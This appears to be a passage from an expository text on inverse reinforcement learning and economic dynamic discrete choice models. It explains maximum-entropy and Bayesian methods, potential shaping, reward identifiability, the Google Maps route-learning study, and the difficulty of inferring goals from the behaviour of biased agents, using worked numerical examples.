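The Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods give different predictions when a road forks. Suppose one road runs straight to the woman's house, another splits into two streets that both lead there, and all three routes are equally good. The Bayesian method gives each road a probability of one half. The maximum-entropy method gives each route a probability of one third, so it predicts that she will take the forking road two thirds of the time. Rawat and Rust consider the Bayesian answer biased towards paths with few branches. But if the two branches are nearly identical, one half is more believable, for the same reason that adding a blue bus to a route already served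 by an otherwise identical red one does not persuade drivers to leave their cars at home.

### How economists reached the same formula

In 1987 John Rust published a study of how a manager decided when to replace bus engines. It extended random utility models from single choices to sequences, and economists call such models dynamic discrete choice models. Bellman's equation normally gives one best action in each state, but people in what looks like the same state do different things, so Rust had to account for this variation.

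His solution was to add to each reward a random shock ε(a) that only the person sees, as in other random utility models. She picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). When she looks ahead, she does not yet know the later shocks, so the value of a future state is an average over them:

V(s) = E[ max over a of ( Q(s, a) + ε(a) ) ]

If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero, this average works out as

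V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

Once the values of Q are fixed, the choice in each state is an ordinary random utility choice, so the logit formula applies, with Q(s, a) in place of v(a). Machine-learning researchers call this formula the softmax. With β = 1, these are the equations of the maximum-entropy method. If two streets both have a Q of zero, V is ln 2, or about 0.69, because each evening she can take whichever street suits her better. This is also the entropy of an even choice between them. Rawat and Rust show that, in general, the expected value of the unseen shocks equals the entropy term.

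The models' equations agree, but they explain her variable behaviour differently. In Rust's model she chooses perfectly every time, for reasons that are partly hidden. In the maximum-entropy literature her policy is random, as if she valued randomness for its own sake, and Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why anyone would. The Bayesian method treats the variation as error. Rust's model also requires the shocks to be independent from one step to the next, which rules out a mood that lasts all week. Economists accept this assumption and the Gumbel distribution largely because the alternatives take far more computation.

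### The bakery calculation

Suppose an observer watches the woman on evenings when the bakery is closed and on evenings when it is open. As with single choices, the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals β times the difference in their values, which are now Q-values. With the bakery closed, she takes the short street 90% of the time. If we set β = 1, which only fixes the unit of measurement, ten extra minutes of walking must lower Q by ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.20.

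With the bakery open, she takes the long street 80% of the time, so that street is now better by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The extra walking still lowers its reward by 2.20, so passing the open bakery must lower the other street's reward by 2.20 + 1.39, or about 3.58 using unrounded values. At 0.22 per minute, that is as bad as about 16 minutes of walking.

The calculation depends on several assumptions.

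| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| She knows whether the bakery is open before she picks a street | Her wrong guesses blur the two cases, and 3.58 is too low |
| Ten extra minutes cost her the same on both kinds of evening | Part of the 3.58 belongs to something else, such as better weather when the bakery is open |
| Passing the closed bakery costs her nothing | 3.58 is only the extra cost of its being open, and walking costs more than 0.22 per minute |
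| Her choices are equally noisy on both kinds of evening | If she is more erratic when it is open, 3.58 is too low |
| Once she is home, it makes no difference which way she came | The figures include later consequences, such as a spoiled dinner |
| The percentages are exact | With 20 evenings of each kind, one more short walk past the closed bakery changes 2.20 to 2.94 and 16 minutes to 15 |

The maximum-entropy method gives the same answer. Its features could be extra minutes walked and open bakeries passed. If the two kinds of evening are equally common, she averages 4.5 extra minutes and passes an open bakery on 10% of evenings. With both weights at zero, the model predicts 5 extra minutes and 25%. Both figures are too high, so the computer lowers both weights until the predictions match her behaviour, at −0.22 per minute and −3.58 per open bakery.

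The observer had to attach the cost to passing the bakery, because modelling the open bakery only as an extra choice on the short street, where she can go in or walk on, would not explain why she avoids it. In Bellman's equation an extra action can never lower the value of a state, and in the soft version it always raises it, so an agent who plans this way would take the short street at least as often when the bakery is open. To account for a woman who avoids the bakery because she knows she would give in, the observer must add a cost for temptation or give up the assumption that she plans this way.

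### What the reward adds to imitation

Economists who want to predict the effects of a new policy need accurate estimates of the rewards. Researchers who want a machine to perform a task such as driving may need only a reward that leads to good driving, even if no human driver has that reward.

Imitation learning fits the policy directly, by predicting the action from the state, without inferring a reward. For the woman walking home, it would record only the 90% and 80%. Suppose the town then opens a path that avoids the bakery and takes only five minutes longer than the short street. The recorded percentages can't be used to predict how often she will take the path, but the inferred rewards can. If each extra minute lowers her reward by the same amount, the reward is −1.10 for the path, −2.20 for the long street and −3.58 for the short street with the bakery open. The logit formula then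 predicts that she will take the path on about 71% of evenings when the bakery is open.

Imitating people's choices can be enough to compare policies, without recovering the true reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) treats the logarithm of the fitted action probabilities as a reward. If people choose according to the softmax formula, and the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same, this substitute gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the true reward does. An observer still needs the true reward to predict what happens when the world changes, or to interpret the reward.

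### Route preferences in Google Maps

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of uses trips recorded by Google Maps. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes, Abueg and colleagues modelled the world's roads as a Markov decision process with about 200 million states. Each state is a road segment, and each action is a turn onto the next one. Each step has a negative reward that depends on factors such as predicted travel time, distance, road surface and speed limit. They trained the model on 110 million routes and tested it on another 10 million, all from the same two weeks.

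Learning rewards instead of a policy made the problem manageable. A policy needs separate probabilities for every destination because the best turn depends on where the driver is going. The reward for a road segment is the same for every destination, so Google can calculate it once, store it, and use an ordinary route-finding algorithm whenever somebody asks for directions.

Barnes and colleagues' headline result is a 16–24% improvement in "route quality", the share of test trips where the model's best route matched the one the person took, segment for segment. The improvement is relative to a baseline that combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties for such things as U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, which is about 7 percentage points, or a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%,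 a relative gain of 24.1%. The two-wheeler result comes from tests in nine metropolitan areas, because worldwide data were not available.

An exact match is a strict test, since a route that differs by one side street counts as wrong. A more lenient measure is the fraction of all segments in either route that the two routes share. Its average for driving worldwide rose only from 0.69 to 0.72. Neither measure shows whether travellers liked their routes. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, many of whom presumably followed its suggestions, so matching their routes may partly mean matching what Google Maps had suggested.

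Much of the gain may also not reflect preferences. Nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters are separate adjustments for individual links in the road network. For driving in the nine areas, the baseline matched 42.7% of routes, a neural network using general features of roads matched 46.3%, and adding the individual adjustments raised this to 50.3%. The adjustments account for slightly more than half of the gain, and Barnes and colleagues found that they tend to highlight errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate never closes. The model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment. This improves directions by cancelling the map error, so it isn't evidence that drivers prefer gated roads.

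The choice of algorithm mattered much less than the choice of reward model. With the same neural network and individual adjustments, the Bayesian method matched 49.9% of driving routes in the nine areas, the maximum-entropy method matched 50.1%, and a new method that combines them matched 50.3%. The new method treats the driver's choices as probabilistic for a fixed number of steps and then assumes that the driver follows the single best route. With ten steps, it trained 70% faster than the maximum-entropy method. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, considering many routes for the near part of a trip and approximating the rest, but an improvement of 0.2 percentage points over the maximum-entropy method is weak evidence for that.

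The maximum-entropy method can fail on road networks if the penalty for each road segment is too small. The number of possible routes then grows with length faster than the probability of each route shrinks, and the modelled driver never reaches the destination. The researchers avoided this by choosing the starting values and learning rates carefully. Training the final worldwide model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

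### Methods that avoid solving the problem again and again

Most of the methods described so far solve some form of Bellman's equation for every trial reward. The computation this requires grows quickly with the number of quantities that describe the state. If there are six quantities and each can take ten values, there are a million states, and one pass through Bellman's equation in general takes a number of operations proportional to the square of the number of states.

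Guided cost learning, from 2016, reduces computation by running reinforcement learning for only a few steps after each change to the reward. It also replaces the list of features with a neural network. Adversarial methods train a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the machine's, while the machine learns to produce behaviour that the classifier cannot tell from the expert's. These methods need only samples of behaviour, not explicit transition probabilities.

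The best-known adversarial method, generative adversarial imitation learning, copies behaviour well, but the reward implicit in its classifier depends on the training environment. In 2018, Justin Fu and colleagues changed the classifier to separate the immediate reward from the future reward that a state makes possible. They tested both methods on a simulated four-legged "ant" by disabling two of its legs. The policy from the older method failed completely, but the ant learned to crawl when they retrained it with the reward from the new method. Rawat and Rust point out that the guarantee behind this result requires each action to have only one possible outcome in a given state, and rewards to depend only on the state. These conditions seldom hold in economic problems.

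In 1993, the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to use observed choice frequencies instead of repeatedly solving the decision problem. Several recent methods combine this idea with machine learning and work directly from recorded transitions, without a separate model of how the world behaves. These methods assume that people's expectations match what usually happens, so they would give wrong results for a woman who mistakenly believes that the short street is closed.

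*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* reduces the whole task to two standard ones. The observer first trains a classifier to estimate π(a | s), the probability of each action in each state. The observer also has to fix part of the reward in advance, for example by setting the reward for one reference action a₀ to zero in every state. Regression then solves

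Q(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + γ E[ Q(s′, a₀) ]

and the reward for action a is Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀). The equation is linear and contains no trial reward, so the observer never has to search over reward functions.

Some problems have a natural reference action. In a 2026 study of people who read serialised fiction, Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. This let them use the chapters' text to estimate what readers gained from continuing, and to simulate different ways of charging for episodes. The walk home has no such reference action. If the observer sets the reward for the short street to zero every evening, the long street is worth −2.20 when the bakery is closed and +1.39 when it is open. These numbers reproduce her choices exactly, but passing the open bakery now carries no penalty.

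## Why even perfectly rational behaviour fits many goals

A man who walks from room A to room B and stays there may like B or dislike A. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses much the same example to show that the same behaviour can have opposite explanations. If there are only two rooms, the difference hardly matters, because a reward of 1 per minute in B and 0 in A leads to the same behaviour as 0 in B and −1 in A. The difference matters once there is a third room that he has no feelings about. If he likes B, he will stay there, but if he only dislikes A, he will be just as content in the new room.

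We can assume that the man is perfectly rational, meaning that he always takes an action with the highest expected discounted total reward, given his beliefs. We can also assume that the observer has watched him long enough to know what he would do in every state. A reward function is identifiable if such data leave only one candidate. They always leave infinitely many, so researchers try to work out exactly which ones remain and when the differences between them matter.

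Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best plan unchanged, and the scale matters only if someone wants to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Adding a constant to every reward is also harmless if the process never ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, an extra 1 at each step raises the total of every plan by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. But if the process can end, the extra 1 favours longer plans, adding 1.9 to the total for a two-step walk and 2.71 for a three-step walk.

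A reward of zero everywhere fits any policy, as work on the linear-programming method showed. Any constant reward also fits any policy if the process never ends. The observer has to rule these rewards out by assumption, because further observation of a perfect maximiser can't rule them out.

### Potential shaping

Researchers discovered a less obvious ambiguity while working on how to train computer programs. Engineers often give a learning program extra rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping, because a program rewarded only at the end may take a very long time to get there. Badly chosen extra rewards change what the program learns. For example, a robot that gains a point for each step towards a door and loses nothing for stepping back can collect points forever by going back and forth.

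Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which extras are safe. Attach any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s. Then add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The best policy stays the same whatever the potentials are. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, this is the only kind of change that is safe without further assumptions about the environment.

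For example, a woman can go from her office (A) to her home (C) by an eastern road that passes through a square (B), or by a western road that leads straight home. Suppose γ is 0.9, the square has a potential of 10, and the office and home each have a potential of zero. The step into the square gains 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and the step out of it loses 10.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
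| Turn east at A and arrive at B | 0 | 9 |
| Continue from B to C | 0 | −10 |
| Whole eastern route | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0 |
| Turn west at A and arrive at C | 1 | 1 |

She prefers the western road by 1 under both reward functions, so she behaves the same way. But someone who took the shaped rewards to describe her wishes would conclude that she loves arriving at the square and hates leaving it.

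The cancellation works for plans of any length. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so it cancels out. All plans that start from the same state therefore change by the same amount, and their order stays the same. If the process ends, the final state must have a potential of zero, because otherwise the agent would get a bonus for arriving there that is never subtracted.

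Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which differences between rewards cannot be detected from several kinds of data. If an agent chooses by the softmax formula with a known amount of noise, the observer cannot rule out potential shaping or tell how a reward is divided among the possible outcomes of one action. Suppose the light at a crossing is red half the time, and the woman picks her street before she can see it. A reward of −2 for a red light and 0 for a green one has the same average as a reward of −1 for each, so she would make the same choices in both cases.

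Even more goals fit the behaviour of an agent who always takes the best action. The observer can assign any value to each state, choose rewards for the agent's actual choices that agree with those values, and then give each rejected action any reward low enough to make it worse than the chosen one. If a woman always takes the best of three streets, her choices don't show which of the other two she would prefer if that street closed. If she sometimes takes the other two because of a passing mood, the observer can compare how often she takes each.

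### The economists' version

Economists encountered the same problem. Rawat and Rust trace it through work by Hotz and Miller in 1993, Rust in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. In Rust's model, as in the bakery calculation, an observer can use choice probabilities to infer differences in Q between actions in the same state, but not the level of Q in any state, which is what potential shaping changes.

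Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With ten states and three actions, there are 30 unknown rewards. The three choice probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the observer has only 20 independent numbers, ten too few. The missing ten correspond to one potential for each state. If the observer must also infer the person's discount factor and what she expects each action to lead to, there are another 271 unknowns and no more data.

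One reward that fits is the logarithm of the choice probabilities, the same substitute that is good enough for comparing policies. If a woman takes the short street 90% of the time and the long street otherwise, the short street gets a reward of ln 0.9, or −0.11, and the long street gets ln 0.1, or −2.30. The soft value of that state is then ln(0.9 + 0.1), which is zero. Every other state also has a soft value of zero, so an agent with these rewards has no reason to care where an action leads. It still acts just like an agent that has the true rewards and plans years ahead. Its rewards are the true ones after shaping, with each state's true value as its potential.

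*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that this construction works for any policy that gives every action some probability. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the person was maximising anything. The generalised axiom in the theory of demand is different because a shopper's choices can violate it.

### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity in the inferred reward doesn't matter for a particular use if all the rewards that fit the data would lead to the same answer. For most kinds of data, including softmax choices, this is true when the reward is used to compute the best policy for the environment in which the person was observed. A robot that learned the shaped rewards in the table would correctly take the western road.

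Noiseless rankings of whole courses of action can fail the test if outcomes are uncertain. Suppose someone ranks three outcomes as best, middling and worst. To predict whether she would prefer the middling outcome for certain or an even chance of the best or the worst, an observer needs to know how much she prefers each outcome to the next.

The more serious failures come when the world changes. Suppose the town builds a bypass, so that turning east at the office now leads straight home without going through the square. The true rewards are still 0 for turning east and 1 for turning west. But if the robot stored its rewards by state and action, it still expects 9 for turning east, and it no longer loses 10 by leaving the square, so it takes the wrong road. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes this failure in general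 terms and tests a remedy for it in the experiment with the disabled ant.

Storing the reward by destination as well does not help much, because the robot has never seen anyone go straight home by the eastern road. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on an action's outcome, the average reward in the new environment could be anything for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed. For example, if the town sets the crossing light permanently to green, the person who loses 2 at a red light is now better off by 1 on average, while the person who loses 1 either way gains nothing, even though their earlier choices were identical.

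Fu and colleagues address this by making the learned reward depend only on the current state. The observer then cannot attach a false 9 to turning east, because any reward she assigns to the office counts equally for both roads. They prove that, under certain conditions on the environment, such a reward leads to the right behaviour however the transitions change. This works only if the person's true reward also depends solely on their current state. A state-only reward would be wrong for anyone who minds walking to a place more than taking the bus there.

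A wrong discount factor can also lead the planner to choose the wrong road, even if the roads stay the same. The shaped eastern route totals zero only at γ = 0.9. A planner with γ = 0.5 would value it at 9 − 5 = 4 and choose it over the western road, which is worth 1. For a planner with γ = 0.99, it would be worth −0.9. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves a general result that also covers people who don't discount by a constant factor. If the person and the planner weight the next step's reward differently, any reward function she might have can be replaced with another that leaves her behaviour unchanged but gives the planner a different best policy.

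More reward functions also fit the behaviour if the observer does not know the person's discount factor, γ. If the person takes a reward of 5 now instead of a different one at the next step, the later reward could be worth up to 10 to her with γ = 0.5, but only about 5.6 with γ = 0.9. Economists often assume a value for γ. According to Rawat and Rust, Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord showed in 2020 that an observer can identify γ from data by restricting the rewards in certain ways and assuming that the person's expectations are accurate.

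### Beliefs and preferences

That last assumption is strong, because people act on what they believe will happen. The bakery calculation gave the woman walking home a penalty of 3.58 for passing the open bakery, equivalent to about 16 extra minutes of walking, and treated it as a dislike.

But she may have no feelings about the bakery and believe, wrongly, that fumes from its ovens damage her lungs. Only the probability she gives to the harm, multiplied by how much she would mind it, affects her choice. She would choose in the same way if she were

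- certain of harm as bad as 16 minutes of walking
- 82% sure of harm as bad as 20 minutes
- 41% sure of harm as bad as 40 minutes.

In Bellman's equation, her beliefs enter as the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which multiply the values of the states that may follow. Watching her for longer would not separate her beliefs from those values. Passing the bakery would not correct her beliefs either, since she would not notice whether it had harmed her lungs. She is still perfectly rational in the sense used here, because she does the best she can given what she believes.

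How best to help her depends on which explanation is right. If she dislikes the bakery, a navigation app should keep routing her around it. If she is worried about fumes, someone should tell her that the ovens are electric. Telling her would also help test the two explanations, because she should switch to the short street only if she had been avoiding the fumes.

Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate those probabilities from what happens and treat them as known. This assumption may be roughly true in a familiar setting where people quickly see the results of their actions. Here, though, the real chance of harm is zero, so the observer would wrongly count the whole 3.58 as dislike, and nothing would alert them to the mistake.

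The observer can also assume the goal and infer the beliefs. In a 2025 study cited by Rawat and Rust, Anderson and colleagues inferred what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of their serve affects their chance of winning the game. Professionals presumably want to win, so the researchers set the reward to 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. They also had to restrict the form the beliefs could take. Few situations outside sport have such an obvious goal. Share prices, for example, depend on both what investors expect and what they want, and neither is known.

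### What narrows the possibilities, and at what price

Watching the same person in a second environment is probably the most convincing way to narrow the possibilities. If the woman has the shaped rewards, she should switch to the eastern road as soon as the bypass opens. If she keeps going west, the observer can rule out the false 9.

To see how far this goes, consider a softmax chooser with β = 1. Any reward that fits her behaviour in one environment has the form

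r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the observer knows everything on the right except the state values V. A second environment gives a second expression of this kind, with its own policy, transitions and values, and the two must agree for every state and action. With ten states and three actions, that makes 30 equations in 20 unknowns. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when 19 of these equations are independent. In general the number is twice the number of states, less one.

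*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) concludes that two environments are typically enough. If they differ sufficiently, either one reward fits the behaviour in both, up to a constant, or none does. The second possibility is useful because it lets the observer discover that the model is wrong. Two people with the same rewards but different discount factors can also replace two environments, although it is hard to see how an observer would know that their rewards were the same. Even with one person, the observer must assume that her reward stays fixed while her surroundings change. If a bypass brings noise and traffic to the eastern road, the woman might avoid it for reasons she did not have before.

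Asking people to compare short stretches of behaviour can reveal rewards that watching them cannot. If someone compared the single step from the office to the square with taking no step, their answer would show whether that step is worth 9 or nothing. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons like this determine the reward of every possible step, provided that people answer according to the logit formula with a known amount of noise. Comparisons of complete journeys from the same starting point do not rule out shaping. The result for single steps also requires people to judge a step without thinking about where it leads, which seems a lot to ask.

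Economists more often fix the reward for one action in each state. In the example with ten states, this supplies the ten numbers the observer was missing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that it is also enough to know the average reward of some reference policy in each state. In medicine, the reference could be standard care, if there are records of how patients in each condition fared under it. This is less arbitrary than setting the reward for doing nothing to zero, but it assumes that the recorded outcome measures everything the doctors were trying to achieve. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. This happened when setting the reward for the short street to zero on every evening made the penalty for passing the open bakery disappear.

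Shehab and colleagues study people whose rewards may change over time, which makes the problem worse because every time step adds new potentials. They rely on simplicity, choosing the reward sequence that changes least often from all those that fit. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending the period that a single reward function can explain until none fits, then starting a new period. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes, and it runs in a reasonable amount of time. They also propose a version that looks for rewards built from as few features as possible. The simplest explanation is often a sensible guess and easier to interpret. But if a person's tastes drift a little every day, the algorithm will still report the fewest changes that could account for what she did.

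The observer may also report every reward function that fits the behaviour instead of choosing one. Outside Kalman-style control problems, this is practical because the conditions on the reward are often linear inequalities, so a computer can check whether a conclusion holds for every reward that satisfies them. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about new policies are the same for every reward in the set.

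Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend this approach to several demonstrators, none of whom needs to be perfect. The observer specifies how far each demonstrator might fall short of the best possible result, and keeps only the rewards under which the shortfall is within that limit. The feasible set contains the rewards that meet this condition for every demonstrator, so adding demonstrators can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

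The set of possible rewards may not shrink by much. It is guaranteed to shrink if the new demonstrator's declared shortfall is less than the share of time spent on new combinations of state and action, divided by the number of combinations already seen. If earlier demonstrators covered 100 combinations and the newcomer spends 10% of the time on new ones, the shortfall must be below 0.001, on a scale where the rewards for all combinations add up to 1. A reward that is equal everywhere stays in the set however many demonstrators there are, so Kim and colleagues still need an extra rule for picking a useful reward. If a demonstrator's declared shortfall is too small, the observer may exclude the true reward, and no later demonstration can bring it back.

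## Inferring the goals of people who make mistakes

A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. An observer who assumes that the student chose well, apart from random slips, might conclude that the student enjoys losing sleep or doesn't care about submitting. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show what the observer's assumption, called noisy rationality, leaves out. The student's mistake was the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long tasks take. Random slips tend to average out over many observations, but a systematic mistake like this one leads the observer to infer the same wrong goal repeatedly.

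The natural remedy is to infer people's mistakes together with their goals, but no amount of observed behaviour is enough to do this by itself.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into two parts. The reward function R describes what she wants. The planner p is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all her skills, biases and errors. A pair (p, R) fits her policy π if

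p(R) = π

The observer is assumed to know a person's whole policy already, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so watching her in another town would add no information. With a perfectly rational person, however, observations in a second environment can remove much of the ambiguity about their goals.

Every reward function R fits an observed policy π, because R can be paired with a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. If a woman walks home by the street without a bakery, she may hate pastry and be good at avoiding it, or love pastry and be bad at getting it. She may even want above all to visit the moon, but have a planner that produces the same walk home whatever she wants.

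An assistant that acts on the wrong R can do a lot of harm. A policy's regret under R is the highest total reward available minus the total the policy earns. Let D be the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least D/2 under some reward function. The proof starts with a reward function under which the best policy beats the worst by D. If the assistant falls short of the best by x, it beats the worst by D − x. Reversing the sign of every reward makes the worst policy the best, and the assistant then falls short of it by D − x. Either x or D − x must be at least D/2.

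Suppose a pastry is worth either +1 or −1 to the woman, and going without has the opposite value. An assistant that always orders pastry, or never does, may lose 2 compared with the better choice. One that tosses a coin loses 1 on average whichever she prefers, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss. These are worst-case figures, and an assistant with good reason to think she likes pastry could do much better. But it cannot get that reason from her behaviour without assuming something about her planner.

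### Why simplicity does not help

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists usually choose a simple one. An observer could likewise choose the simplest pair of planner and reward. The most general measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. The observer would hope that the simplest pair describes a recognisable person, who wants certain things and makes certain mistakes.

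Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and follows a routine |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does |
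| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option |

Suppose the shortest program for some sensible pair has a million characters. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns it into a program for π. A few more lines turn that into a program for any of the absurd pairs. For the greedy pair, these lines define a reward of 1 for an action that matches π and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. If the additions take 200 characters in total, no absurd pair needs more than 1,000,200. The same reasoning applies to the simplest pair of all, so no absurd pair needs a much longer program than that one.

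Behaviour that fits the sensible pair (p, R) also fits the pair (−p, −R). The planner −p treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. If the behaviour fits a woman who wants to be healthy and sometimes gives in to pastry, it also fits a woman who wants to be unhealthy and usually fails. The two descriptions are about equally long.

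Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, but they only conjecture that the sensible pair is substantially more complex than the absurd ones. The conjecture matters because a simplicity prior typically gives a pair of length K bits a weight of 2^(−K). If the sensible pair were 100 bits longer, the odds against it would be about 10³⁰ to one. If it were about as long as the others, it would still be a serious candidate.

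Armstrong and Mindermann first support the conjecture by arguing that human error is detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify the size of every such bias. But a full record of behaviour already includes what people pay, and the conjecture requires the split to contain information that the policy does not. For this extra information, they point to disagreement about what is rational. Judgements differ between cultures and between people in the same culture, and one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions. Choosing one split therefore means deciding many things that the policy does not determine. They add that thousands of years of thinking about rationality have produced no simple rule for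 making the split.

The disagreement is good evidence that no short rule would satisfy everybody, but weaker evidence that no short rule could be acceptable to most people. The long failure to find one is also weaker evidence than it seems, because hardly anyone who thought about rationality before the twentieth century was looking for an algorithm.

### Can anything else supply the answer?

Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result fails in some languages. Someone could design a language in which the program for the sensible pair is the single character 0, but they would have to know the sensible pair already.

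The choice of language also affects whether a simplicity prior favours a pair or its negative. If the two minus signs add ten bits to the negative's description, the prior favours the version without them by about 1,000 to one. In a language whose basic operation is to find the lowest number rather than the highest, the prior could favour the negative instead.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider adding a program's running time to its length, but the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy itself. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would rule out the three pairs in the table, but an observer could still use the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

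Evidence other than behaviour, such as the woman's thoughts, is more promising. Asking her what she wants doesn't provide such evidence, because her answer is an action that π already includes, and treating it as sincere is an assumption about her planner. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to illustrate how knowing someone's thoughts could help. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his confidence means he has the tens. These opposite goals produce the same call. If we could read Alice's algorithm, we could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are good or bad.

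That would settle the matter only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. Nothing in a brain is labelled, so someone has to decide which activity counts as a belief and which as a wish. Such evidence narrows the possibilities, but inferring the goal still requires an assumption that links it to the mechanism.

Stuart Russell, who wrote the early paper on inverse reinforcement learning with Ng, has questioned whether the result matters in practice. He argued that when Garry Kasparov won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, it would be ridiculous to suggest that Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake. Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but replied that he had himself tried to lose to his young daughter without making it obvious, and had sometimes failed. We can tell these cases apart because we know that world champions care about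 public matches with $700,000 at stake and that parents like to encourage their children.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for such background beliefs about which goals people are likely to have and what counts as a mistake. An observer cannot learn these assumptions from behaviour. Economists also need them to judge the welfare of people who make mistakes. Since people often agree about what others want, they must share many of these assumptions, and an observer could try to adopt them. This is a reasonable response to the theorem, which shows only that behaviour is not enough by itself.

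Armstrong later proposed that language models could supply the assumptions, because they learn from text in which people constantly explain one another's behaviour. He told GPT-3, a model from 2020, that Kasparov had made a poor queen move against Deep Blue, and asked whether Kasparov wanted to win. The answer was yes. When Armstrong changed the opponent to a young daughter whom Kasparov was trying to encourage, the answer was that Kasparov probably cared more about her enjoyment than about winning. A few prompts are weak evidence, and the second mentioned the encouragement, which gave away most of the answer. Later models are far more capable, but some limits of the proposal remain. A language model works from a description of behaviour, and whoever writes the description has already done some of the interpreting. The text it learned from also contains people's disagreements, not just their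 shared assumptions.

### Temptation and false beliefs

Researchers can also write down a particular mistake and infer its size together with the goal. Evans and colleagues, whose map had a doughnut shop and a vegetarian café, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies a reward that is d steps away by

1 / (1 + kd)

where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 today. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, by $3.44 to $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, the person changes her mind and takes the $100.

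Her response depends on whether she anticipates this. A naive discounter expects to stick to her plan, while a sophisticated one correctly predicts that she won't. Suppose the woman at the corner gains 12 units of pleasure from a pastry and loses 21 units one step later, when she feels ill. The bakery door is one step from the corner, k = 1, and she loses 0.5 units by taking the longer street.

| Planner | At the corner | At the bakery door |
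|---|---|---|
| No discounting | Expects to walk past, so takes the short street | 12 − 21 = −9, so she walks past |
| Naive | Eating is worth 12/2 − 21/3 = −1, so she expects to walk past and takes the short street | 12 − 21/2 = 1.5, so she goes in |
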